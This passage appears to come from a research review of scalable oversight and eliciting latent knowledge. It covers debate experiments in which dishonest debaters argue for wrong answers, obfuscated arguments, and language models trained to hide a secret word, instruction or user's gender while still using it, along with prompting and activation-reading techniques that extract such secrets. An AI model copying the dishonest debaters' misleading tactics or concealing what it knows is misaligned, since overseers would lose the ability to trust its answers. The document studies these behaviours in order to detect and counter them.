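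The team also measured each model's persuasiveness by having it argue both sides equally often and counting how often judges chose the answer it argued for. This calculation doesn't require the correct answers, so developers could use the same measure to train a model on questions that nobody can mark. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

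The result for consultants shows on a small scale the danger of rewarding whatever convinces an ignorant overseer. When the researchers selected arguments by their appeal to a model that had not read the story, the judge's conclusions got worse. An opponent who had read the story reversed the effect. But the researchers only selected among finished arguments and did not change the debaters' weights. Valentine, a co-author, thought this a reasonable approximation of a moderate amount of training but noted that real training would push the models much harder.

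*Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that the judge model in these consultancies was too easy to exploit, because it believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Michael and other researchers later trained a better-calibrated judge and a Llama debater, and again found that stronger debaters led to more accurate judgments.

Developers have since replaced the models in these experiments several times. The results show that debate could help a judge who could not read the text, and that GPT-4's failure to benefit from debate in 2023 was not a permanent limitation of language models.

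### What the quotes do

The quote tool works well for these questions because the story almost always contains passages that bear on them, both debaters can find those passages, and the judge can trust that the quoted words are real. The honest debater in *The Cool War* won by showing the judge the invoice. Noticing that the scenes with the invoice came after the sale took some patience but no special knowledge of espionage.

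The judges seem to have understood how much depended on the quotes. Of the sixteen judges for Khan and colleagues who filled in a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes. The researchers also found that in 26% of the debates that went wrong, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate by quoting.

They also tested the tool directly, with GPT-4-Turbo as both expert and judge. The experts could only quote in one version, only argue in another, and do both in a third. In both debate and consultancy, judges were least accurate when they saw only arguments. They were most accurate when they saw only quotes, because experts defending the wrong answer used free prose effectively. The team kept the prose in its main experiments because people find it more natural to read.

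Khan and colleagues note that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and a judge who can't read the original couldn't find out. In *The Cool War*, for example, the dishonest debater could have said that the captain found no invoice, and the judge would have had only the debaters' conflicting claims to go on.

Debate may keep some of its benefit without the quotes. A dishonest debater has to keep an invented account consistent under attack, while the honest debater can draw on a story that is already consistent. A judge might notice that one side's account is vaguer, or changes when challenged. But the result would then depend on how well the dishonest debater lies, and a more capable model would presumably lie better.

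### A few checks that made judges worse

An informal experiment in 2026 replaced quotes with yes/no checks. The experimenter used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them. Two copies of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable values) debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. The judge was either the same model or a much smaller one with 8 billion parameters. It could not read the descriptions, but in some versions it could ask another model, called the oracle, whether the text supported a claim. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

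| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| 8 billion parameters | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

With no checks and no quotes, the larger judge was wrong in only 6 of 318 debates. This result may not refute the worry about invented stories, because the dishonest debaters were probably not inventing much. In a sample debate, the question was whether a blockade had strengthened one country's economy relative to its rival's. The honest debater said that the country's iron output had overtaken its former bronze output and that the rival had lost 60% of its toll revenue. The dishonest debater accepted both facts, which can make it easier for a judge to decide correctly, and argued only that the first was misleading and the second temporary. The reported results also include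 no judge who saw the questions without a debate, so it is unclear how many answers could be guessed from the wording.

A single check raised the larger judge's errors from 6 to 28. In about 60% of the cases where checks turned a right verdict into a wrong one, this judge had checked a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle had rejected it. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said the government paid but did not mention a dispute. The oracle should have answered that the text did not address the point, but it answered "no", which hurt the honest side.

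The smaller judge more often made a different mistake. It confirmed that a claim by the dishonest debater was true, then treated the claim as support for the wrong answer, though it was irrelevant. The judge in *The Cool War* made much the same mistake for one round, when Pashkov's genuine remark about disturbances near the United States seemed to explain the sale.

The two kinds of evidence also differ in who chooses them. Debaters who know the story choose the quotes, so the honest debater can go straight to the decisive passage. In the 2026 experiment, the judge chose the checks without knowing which facts mattered. In a related result, Khan and colleagues had found that human judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who only read the finished transcript. Reliable facts may therefore help an overseer much less when no informed party chooses them.

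This evidence is weak because one person ran the experiment on a small budget, only 39 debates used the 20-check version, and the most common fault with the larger judge came partly from the oracle's design. Manifund's *Testing failure modes of debate style AI control schemes*, a funding request to repeat and extend the work, calls it small-scale and says the failures might be artifacts of the design.

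### Judges as capable as the debaters

Changing the judge affected the results more than the checks did. With no checks, the dishonest debater won 1.9% of the time when the judge was as capable as the debaters and 18.6% with the weaker judge, although neither judge could read the story. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had raised this issue when Khan and colleagues published their results in 2024.

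Greenblatt liked the paper but thought its abstract claimed too much. He argued that debate over a hidden passage is a narrow test, and that it effectively assumes the AI and its judge are equally smart and differ only in what they know. He thought future overseers might be in that position, but that this was far from certain. He understood that researchers had obtained negative results on other tasks, so he wanted readers to see the paper as having found one case where debate works well. He suggested a more natural test in which a notably weaker model judges debates about physics questions, and its answers are compared with those it gives unaided.

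He also thought the design was probably reasonable for its time, because only the strongest models seemed able to judge a debate usefully. GPT-3.5 would have been too weak a judge, and GPT-4 would have been too close in ability to the debaters for much of an effect to appear.

Valentine agreed about the narrowness and said the team would qualify the abstract. By its last revision, in July 2024, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* named the QuALITY task in its abstract and described the judges as lacking information but otherwise as capable as the experts.

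Valentine added that the team had first tried debates in which the judge and debaters had the same information, but had not got them to work. When GPT-4 could already answer most questions, reading a debate mostly added noise to its decision. When it couldn't, other copies of GPT-4 couldn't construct valid arguments either. He did not consider this strong evidence against debate, because the team had spent only a few weeks on it and had trained no models.

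He defended hidden text as a good arrangement for now. Once GPT-5 existed, he wanted GPT-4 to judge debates between the stronger models with nothing hidden. If the debates didn't improve GPT-4's answers on tasks where GPT-5 was much better, he would count that against debate. The two men therefore disagreed only slightly, since both accepted that the experiment isolates a difference in information and that debates without hidden text would be needed to show whether the result extends to a difference in ability.

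### What counts as the true answer

A weaker judge would make the test harder, but that alone would not make a story debate a test of ELK. The correct answer to a QuALITY question is the one its human writer marked correct and other human readers confirmed. Michael and colleagues told their judges to work out which answer that was. They acknowledge that when a question is ambiguous, the debate becomes an argument about what the writer had in mind.

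A model that reported what a careful human reader would believe would therefore get a perfect score. Like the best-human-inference reporter, it would be indistinguishable here from a model that reports what it knows.

The researchers also tell each debater which answer to defend instead of asking what it believes, and half of the debaters have to defend a wrong one. A correct verdict shows that the judge could work out the truth from two opposing arguments. Supporters of debate can reply that this is the necessary first step, since developers could then reward the model that deserves to win. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael says that researchers had shown that debate makes the supervisor more accurate, but had yet to take the next step toward their ultimate goal of training more truthful models.

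The story debates do test whether a judge can see through selective quotation and misleading argument when the debaters can quote the decisive facts. This matters for oversight because an AI system that reports on a company's accounts or a long legal file could mislead people using only accurate quotations. The results suggest that a second system with the same files and the opposite incentive would help.

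The SmartVault has no such passage to quote. The nearest equivalent of the quote tool would be software that certifies a frame of video as exactly what the camera recorded. After a thief has tampered with the camera, the certified frame shows a diamond, so it supports the dishonest debater. The honest debater knows the frame is misleading only through an inference about the tampering, which the owner may be unable to follow.

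Both teams expect debates on other subjects to need evidence other than quotes, such as the result of running a program in a dispute about code, or experimental data in physics. Khan and colleagues add that stronger models may have knowledge stored in their weights ("parametric knowledge") that they can't easily cite and that no particular tool can easily verify.

Michael and colleagues discuss this as "inductive knowledge". Their debaters could settle a question by revealing a few per cent of a story. But someone who has learned a very complex pattern, or learned a pattern from a great many examples, may have no explanation that short, or may not know how to justify the conclusion at all. They give the examples of an expert's trained intuition, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and practical skill at a specialised task, and they think powerful AI systems could hold useful knowledge of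 the same kind. They suggest testing debate on questions that depend on such knowledge, to see whether people can reliably extract it, or designing other methods to extract it.

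## Debates in which nothing is hidden and the debaters simply know more

Several teams have tested whether the results of the story debates extend to a difference in ability. In their debates, nothing is hidden from the judge, but the debaters are better at answering the question.

### Nine sets of questions in 2024

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two designs using nine sets of 128 questions. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Five of those six covered subjects such as mathematics, coding, logic and science, and one asked about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

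When the article was hidden, judges who read a debate were more accurate than judges who answered directly, but less accurate than judges who read the article. On the other tasks, judges moderately weaker than the debaters were slightly more accurate with debate than when answering directly, or no more accurate. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues think consultancy is probably easy to beat because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

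They also let the expert choose its answer, which is closer to asking a model what it believes. A consultant arguing alone convinced judges as easily when its choice was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent also argued, judges rejected wrong choices much more often and accepted right ones slightly less often. This would help an overseer, but a model that sincerely picks the wrong answer has no knowledge of the right one to elicit.

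The knowledge gap in this study came from using a weaker model as the judge. Overall strength is a rough measure of knowledge, since the weaker model may know the answer to a particular question and the stronger one may not. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that the judge models had been trained mainly to answer questions, so judging a debate was unfamiliar to them. The models are now several generations old.

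### People judging claims about science

Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues ran a larger test with people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about developments such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements for three rounds. The judges were not experts, and the researchers told them not to look anything up.

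The study had 507 human judges across five experiments, and its main result comes from 92 of them. Before the debate, 38 of the 92 (41.3%) chose the true statement. Afterwards 53 (57.6%) did, because 19 switched from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. The improvement was statistically significant. Among the 80 people who heard a consultant, the number who were right fell from 41 to 39, while the group's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

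The final accuracy is still modest. Random guessing would have given about 46 correct answers out of 92. People started below that level because about half of them held a false belief about the general topic, and the researchers had written the false statements to fit that belief. Among the people who held it, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. By comparison, judges of the best story debates were right 84% to 88% of the time.

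One debate concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The honest debater cited the Concorde and said that the United States had restricted an existing market by banning such flights. The dishonest debater replied that nobody had yet built a reliable supersonic aircraft, so there was nothing to ban. The judge had no verified quotes and had to decide which account to believe. The result therefore suggests that debate can help people a little even when a dishonest debater can invent facts.

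But these judges were mainly short of information. Anyone could have looked up the Concorde in an encyclopedia, and Carro and colleagues describe their questions as simple in structure but difficult because the content is unfamiliar. The debaters held private facts in their weights instead of in a text. The experiment removes the hidden document but does not show whether a judge can follow a debater who reasons better than the judge does.

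Results for AI judges were mixed. The table shows the judges' accuracy when the researchers had not prompted them to hold any particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

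Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues think the larger models gained little because they probably knew most of the facts already. GPT-4o got 86% of these questions right before the debate, which limits what its result can show about the test Valentine wanted, one with tasks that the debaters could do much better than the judge.

The researchers estimated the knowledge gap between debaters and judges from public benchmark rankings and the judges' lack of expertise. Their most direct measure was each judge's accuracy before the debate. They did not report how accurately Claude Opus 4.5 answered the same questions, arguing that a debater who defends a false statement mainly needs to be persuasive. The size of the gap is therefore unknown. No outside expert checked the statements.

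### Critics who are better than the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured both sides of the gap. They used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, whose solutions are grids of coloured squares. A strong model wrote a solution and defended it, a second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy baseline had no critic. Neither copy had to defend a view it did not hold.

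The judges' scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. The table compares each judge's gain from debate with the share of problems that the two models could solve alone.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
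| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The gains of 1.4 and −0.2 points are indistinguishable from zero.

A wider gap in solving ability did not reliably make debate more useful. On code, the pair with the widest gap gained nothing from debate. In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge, or none.

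Those two judges also checked less. When the smaller gpt-oss model reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had done its own checking 67% to 82% of the time. With a critic, this fell to between 16% and 31%, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Because the critic lacked an advantage in the same cases where the judge did little checking, the experiment cannot show which mattered more. Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis based on only five pairs of models.

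Their measure suits the question better than a general ranking does, but it has a serious limitation for ELK. Elasky and colleagues advise developers to check whether the critic classifies solutions better than the judge before relying on debate. This check requires knowing which solutions are correct, so developers could run it on computer programs that they can test, but not on a question whose answer nobody can verify.

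The critic could also give the judge an input for which a program produces the wrong output, and the judge could work through the program with that input. This serves much the same purpose as a quote from a story and may explain why one criticism was enough. Removing all the later speeches changed at most 6% of verdicts in the pairs that benefited.

A longer exchange may help more during training. In the experiments for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers again created an artificial gap between the debaters and the judge, this time by turning off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The judge's verdicts stayed most reliable when it saw an answer, a criticism and a reply, and least reliable when it saw only the answer. In preliminary tests with a judge at normal strength, the reply gave no advantage. The researchers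 call the evidence tentative.

### A faulty step that neither debater can find

Debate is harder when the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't say where. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after running debates between people about physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a false answer in which every step looked plausible and neither side could find the error.

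The problem arises when an argument is too long for the judge to read. In a recursive debate, the debaters split the argument into parts, choose one part to examine and split it again, until they reach a step simple enough for the judge to check. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and exactly one is false. Halving it ten times leads to a single step. A debater who knows where the error is can lead the judge to it by choosing the half that contains it each time, while one who has to guess at every split has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it.

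Each step of a long argument looks about 99.9% certain to both debaters, yet the honest one may be sure that the conclusion is false. This debater can tell the judge only that there must be an error somewhere, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. In both cases, the judge checks a step and finds it correct. Checking 50 steps of the flawed argument at random would find the error only about 5% of the time.

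Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can find out which.

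In this case, the honest debater could still show the judge the quick test. But a physicist who rejects an answer on trained intuition may have nothing comparable to show a layperson. Such intuition is an example of the inductive knowledge that Michael and colleagues describe.

An honest debater who knows something without citable evidence can state the conclusion briefly but has no passage, test result or faulty step to show the judge. Debates about stories mostly avoid this problem because the debaters can search the text for evidence.

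Obfuscated arguments do not require an ontology mismatch, because each of the 1,024 steps can be in plain language that the judge understands. Solving the problem of obfuscated arguments would therefore remove an obstacle to debate without solving ELK. According to the original report, ELK could remain unsolved even if debate worked perfectly.

### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the error

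Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to find the error. One debater, the prover, argues for an answer, and the other, the estimator, only gives probabilities. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the main claim is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims. The estimator gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims.
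3. The prover chooses one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They split this subclaim in the same way.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges a question small enough to answer directly.

In the last round, the prover receives *a*(*v* − *p*), where *p* is the estimator's probability, *v* is 1 if the human finds the claim true and 0 if not, and *a* is 1 if the prover said the probability was too low and −1 if too high. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In earlier rounds, the prover earns rewards by detecting when the estimator's new probabilities do not fit the previous ones.

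In the example with 1,024 steps, the estimator can give the whole argument no chance of being sound and each half a 50% chance. Whichever half the prover chooses, the estimator gives each quarter within it a 75% chance. After ten rounds, it gives the one remaining step a 1,023 in 1,024 chance. These figures are all consistent with exactly one error in an unknown place. If the prover claims that the last probability is too low, it usually gains 1/1,024 and very occasionally loses 1,023/1,024. The average is zero, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by hiding the error, even if it doesn't know where the error is either.

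Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover there is an estimator that can, on average, limit the prover's gains from dishonesty in this way with comparable computation. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each round can have only a few. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that relies on the true answers and could not be run in practice, so training would have to find one another way.

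### The assumptions behind the guarantee

An estimator could be just as pessimistic about a sound argument. If it claims that one of 1,024 correct steps is false, an honest prover gains only 1/1,024 for showing that the final step is correct. The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that do not depend heavily on every step.

The formal condition is called stability. Suppose each subclaim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong. An argument is *ρ*-stable if its conclusion then has at most a *ρε* chance of being wrong, however the errors are related. When a claim requires both of its halves to be true, *ρ* is 2. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as *ρ* to the power of the number of rounds. For ten rounds, this is about 1,000 if *ρ* is 2 in each round and about 6 if *ρ* is 1.2.

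Scientific evidence can be much more stable than a chain of deductions. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of the studies support the drug. More than ten of the favourable studies would have to be wrong for the opposite claim to be true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a *ρ* of 4 for this kind of case. If the conclusion required all 60 studies to be right, *ρ* would be 60.

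In July 2026 the authors corrected an error in the theorem's original definition of stability. If no stable argument is available, the corrected protocol tends to reject the prover's claim even when it is true. A dishonest prover cannot exploit this, but the protocol will reject some true answers.

Stability alone might suit implicit knowledge quite well. A judgement learned from a million examples may depend very little on any one of them, just as the drug claim depends little on any one study. However, the theorem also requires provability. The honest prover must be able to answer every subquestion correctly, down to the ones a human judges. There must also be a proof of the answer that someone could check step by step with the help of human judgement.

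Implicit knowledge, as this report uses the term, does not in general meet the second condition. A model may use a pattern in its predictions without holding it as a statement, so it may have no subclaims to offer. It might be able to construct an argument afterwards, but the theorem does not guarantee that such an argument exists or that the model could find it. Without one, the estimator can give the claim a low probability, and the prover cannot show that this is a mistake. The protocol would then protect the judge from false claims but would not extract the model's implicit knowledge.

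Under the theorem's assumptions, developers could at least tell from the prover's average reward whether training with the protocol had succeeded. But they would still need the human's final judgements to be reliable. In the SmartVault, this means reducing a question about tampering to questions the owner can answer correctly, which may be impossible if the tampering relies on physics that no human understands.

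### A geometric model of what debaters know

Debaters can also differ in what they know. Young (2026) claims in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* that one model's knowledge could help draw out another's, and connects this directly to ELK. ELK researchers often look for a probe that reads a model's internal state. Young proposes using a second model trained on different data instead, because each model has to reveal what it knows or lose the debate.

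Young represents the outputs available to each model as a flat subspace of a larger space, like a plane inside a room, and what the judge values as an arrow of length 1. The best score a model can reach alone is the length of the arrow's shadow on that model's subspace. If the better model scores *K* alone, and *η* measures the valuable knowledge that only the other model has, the gain from debate is √(*K*² + *η*²) − *K*.

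If *K* is 0.8, debate adds only about 0.006 when *η* is 0.1, but 0.2 when *η* is 0.6. Two copies of the same model have an *η* of zero, so debate between them adds nothing. Young concludes that researchers should study debates between models with different knowledge, and notes earlier evidence that oversight works better when models are more varied. Young's suggestion is reasonable, and experiments could test it.

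The support for ELK is weaker, because Young's mathematical model assumes much of what needs to be shown. Young states that debate can reach any output that either AI model can represent, but the formula assumes that debate can also reach combinations of their knowledge that neither can represent alone. If debate could reach only the outputs available to one AI model or the other, its best score would equal the better model's score, and the gain from debate would always be zero.

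Young also proves that the two debaters may fail to combine their knowledge if the reward for winning is too large. The calculation assumes a judge who evaluates every output perfectly, and Young's formula measures only how good an output the debaters can produce. Under the formula, two copies of one model have no advantage, but such a pair improved people's accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Both results can hold because the people were imperfect judges who needed help to recognise the truth.

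ELK starts from the same difficulty for the judge. Two models with different training might both represent the tampering in the SmartVault, but even if one said so, the owner would need a reason to believe it over an opponent who said the diamond was safe. Young acknowledges that a real judge might fail to recognise the better answer when only one debater knows it, and leaves the effect of such mistakes to future work.

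## Language models trained to keep a secret

Some researchers train a secret-keeping model, which uses a fact while denying that it knows it, and then try to recover the fact with unusual prompts or by examining the model's activations. Unlike debate, these methods don't rely on an opponent to expose what the model leaves out.

### Three kinds of secret

The first of these models played a version of the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without saying it. In May 2025, Cywiński and colleagues trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with nine billion parameters, each to give hints about a different noun. A stronger model wrote the training conversations, in which a user asks for hints and guesses wrongly. The word never appears in them, so Gemma has to infer it from the hints.

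In October 2025, Cywiński and colleagues trained new forbidden-word models and added two other secrets. For one of these, a model receives an ordinary question and an instruction in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The model learns to follow the instruction without disclosing it. In one training example, the user asks when smartphones were first made, and the encoded instruction is to reply as a telegram. The reply is in capitals, with "STOP" between sentences.

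The last model learns the user's gender from the advice it is trained to give. When a user asks how much iron to eat, the replies recommend 18 mg a day in one version of the training data and 8 mg in the other. No example states the user's gender, though some come close. The 18 mg reply, for instance, begins with what most women need.

| Secret | How the model gets it | Training examples that use it | Training examples that hide it |
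|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden word | Infers it during training | 300 | 150 |
| Encoded instruction | Decodes it from the prompt | 43,092 | 5,000 |
| User's gender | Infers it during training | 500 | 225 |

In most of the training examples that hide the secret, the user demands it and the model politely declines. The gender model was also trained on 75 extra examples that taught it to reply that an AI has no gender, because it had begun to confuse "my gender" with "your gender".

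### Evidence that the models use their secrets

A model that never states a fact may not know it, so the researchers tested whether each model used its secret. They asked the forbidden-word models for a hint about any word, and GPT-4 rated how clearly each of 1,000 hints pointed to the secret word. They gave the encoded-instruction model 20 instructions it had not seen in training. The gender models answered 400 two-option questions, with one option right for a woman and the other for a man.

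The trained models scored far higher than they had before training, and about as high as an untrained model with the secret in its prompt. The gender model gives advice that fits a gender it claims not to know, which is close to the evidence Christiano and colleagues ask for before accepting that a model knows its answer is wrong.

The same test suggests that the denial was narrow. One question asked which pair of sex chromosomes "my body" has. A model that picks two X chromosomes in effect reveals what it withholds when the user asks directly.

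### The auditor

Cywiński and colleagues measured each technique by how much it helped an auditor, a smaller language model, guess the secret. The auditor knows what kind of secret to look for and sees one question, the model's reply and the technique's output. It gets one guess at the word or the gender, and five at the encoded instruction. GPT-4 rates how close each guess at the instruction is in meaning, and the best rating counts, so the scores for this secret measure similarity rather than the share of correct guesses. The researchers chose an auditor for this task that could not decode Base64 by itself.

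One set of questions consisted of ordinary requests, such as for a hint or for advice on posture, and the model's replies to these can reveal something about the secret. The other set consisted of direct requests for the secret, which the model usually refuses. A refusal contains no information about the secret, so any success on these questions comes from the technique.

Unlike a real overseer, the auditor could not hold a conversation with the model, which might have been enough to uncover the secret without any special technique. But it also had an advantage, because the researchers tuned every technique on test questions whose answers they knew. Someone who suspects a real model of hiding something has no such answers to tune on.

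### Prompts that got past the denial

The most successful techniques needed no access to the model's internals. In one, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model finish the sentence. In another, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. The second is based on the idea that training taught the model to keep the secret only when it speaks as the assistant.

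On direct questions, both techniques scored above 90% for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Neither worked well for the forbidden word, which no technique identified more than 7% of the time. Adding random noise to the activations did little to reveal any of the secrets. Filling the prompt with examples of an assistant that gives away secrets also did little, although the models could read only a limited amount of text at once.

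When the auditor began the reply, a model hiding the forbidden word "gold" seldom refused, but it often gave a wrong word, such as "secret". The researchers then asked for the word in other languages. The models still refused when the auditor only asked, but they gave the word far more often when it also began their reply. Cywiński and colleagues suspect that the earlier failure occurred because training had suppressed only the English word, not its translations.

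### Signs of the secret in the activations

A model that uses a secret must represent it somewhere, so the researchers also looked inside the model, mainly with the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a final step turns the last layer's activations into a prediction of the next word. The logit lens applies that final step to an earlier layer to show which words the model would predict at that point. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept.

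Cywiński and colleagues give the example of a model hiding the word "smile". While it wrote its hints, the probability of "smile" rose sharply around layers 30 to 37 and then fell again, so the word never appeared in the text. The probability often rose on small words such as "a" and "the", which a noun might follow.

The table shows how often each method found the word in the May experiment, both across all attempts and in at least one of ten attempts on the same model.

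| Method | All attempts | At least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Trick questions | 2.4% | 17.5% |
| Starting the reply, before any game | 2.0% | 15% |
| Starting the reply, after three turns of the game | 57.5% | 70% |
| Another model guesses from the hints | 54.5% | 95% |
| Logit lens, best guess | 16.5% | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses | 35% | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, best guess | 12% | 35% |
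| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | 35% | 55% |

The other model scored 95% by playing the game as intended, since hints are meant to give the word away. The researchers therefore place little weight on that score. They doubt that guessing would work on a model that was concealing an objective instead of describing a noun.

In the October experiments, activations were useful mainly while the model was using its secret. On ordinary questions, the logit lens and the sparse autoencoders significantly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. They helped less on direct questions, and barely helped when those questions asked for the forbidden word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to reveal a secret without retrieving it. The SmartVault's predictor, however, must take the tampering into account to forecast the footage correctly. In this respect, a secret-keeping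 model that is refusing to answer may be harder to read than the system in the original problem.

### Traces left by training

In the first version of the October paper, prompting scored highest for the encoded instruction and the gender, but reading activations scored highest for the forbidden word. In a later version, prompting scores highest in all three settings, though its lead on the forbidden word means little because the best score there is only 7%.

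The ranking changed because Cywiński and colleagues had retrained two of the models. They had trained the first forbidden-word and gender models only on conversations related to the secrets. They found that this pushed the activations towards the secret in general, which made the techniques that read activations "unrealistically effective" for the forbidden word. They trained the new models on data that was 90% unrelated chat.

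In 2025, Julian Minder and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow subject can leave easily readable patterns in its activations. These patterns reflect what the model was trained on, and they may be present even when the model isn't using that knowledge. A technique that detects them could therefore recover planted secrets reliably and still be useless on knowledge that a model acquired through ordinary training.

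As a control, Cywiński and colleagues also applied the same tools to the original model, before it had learned any secret, and the auditor gained nothing or did worse. The encoded instruction was a partial exception because the original model could already decode some Base64. The control shows that the useful signal came from the added training, but it can't show whether the tools detected the model thinking of gold or only a residue of many conversations about gold.

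Diluting the training data may not remove such traces entirely. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to give bad advice on subjects such as medicine and personal finance, with unrelated chat making up half of the training data. They subtracted the original model's activations from the new model's on the same innocuous prompts. Two techniques could usually identify the subject of the bad advice from the difference. The October models were trained on a larger share of unrelated chat, and nobody compared them with their originals in this way, so it is unclear how much of a trace remains in them.

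### Unwilling or unable

Models learned two of the three secrets through out-of-context reasoning, inferring from their training data something that no single example states. The forbidden-word model, for instance, had no sentence naming its word to copy. This partly answers the sceptic's complaint that private facts are only stored text.

The conclusions are still easy for a person to reach and express. Anyone who read 300 conversations about wedding rings, Olympic medals and alchemists would say "gold". The model already had the word and the concept before it was trained to keep the secret, so it only had to learn which concept the game was about.

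Once a prompt got past the model's training to refuse, the model itself supplied the word "female" or a readable version of the instruction, so no separate translator was needed. The main obstacle to getting these secrets was therefore the model's refusal to answer. In the SmartVault, a system that didn't refuse might still need a reporter to translate its representation of the room into an answer about the diamond.

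A model's willingness to reveal a secret may not fully explain whether it does so. On the questions used for tuning, the researchers tried ten ways of starting the gender model's reply, all of them natural lead-ins to a statement of the user's gender. The success rate ranged from 44.6% to 88.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing. So a model that relied on the user's gender whenever it gave advice could fail to state it even when it was no longer refusing. An overseer who didn't know the user's gender could not have known which of the ten versions to believe.

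The technique in which the model writes the user's next message has another weakness as a solution to ELK, because it has the model predict what a human would write. This gives the right answer about gender because users know their own gender. But a SmartVault owner who has just seen a diamond on the screen would most likely write that the diamond is safe, so a system writing the owner's next message would say the same and become a human simulator.

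The training also did not test whether a model would learn honesty or simulation, because the models learned to refuse from examples of refusals, and no overseer graded their answers on what looked right. Cywiński and colleagues say they aim to find knowledge that a model has but does not express by default, which is a narrower goal than training a model to answer honestly.

### Facts that nobody planted

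Some developers train their models to withhold facts, without any involvement from safety researchers. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied open models from Chinese companies that censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. When asked about these topics, the models often refuse to answer, change the subject or make false claims, but they occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have the knowledge.

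The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, capping the number from each subject. They used ten for tuning and 90 for the test. To find the correct answers, they asked GPT-4.1 mini each question 20 times, kept the facts that came up at least three times, and checked them with another model, which gave them more than 1,500 facts. They counted how many of these facts each censored model mentioned and how many it contradicted.

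Some techniques that had worked on planted secrets failed here. One was having the model write the user's next message, which lowered honesty scores for both main models. The smaller model produced a few uninformative words, while the larger one wrote the message and then answered it with the usual censored reply.

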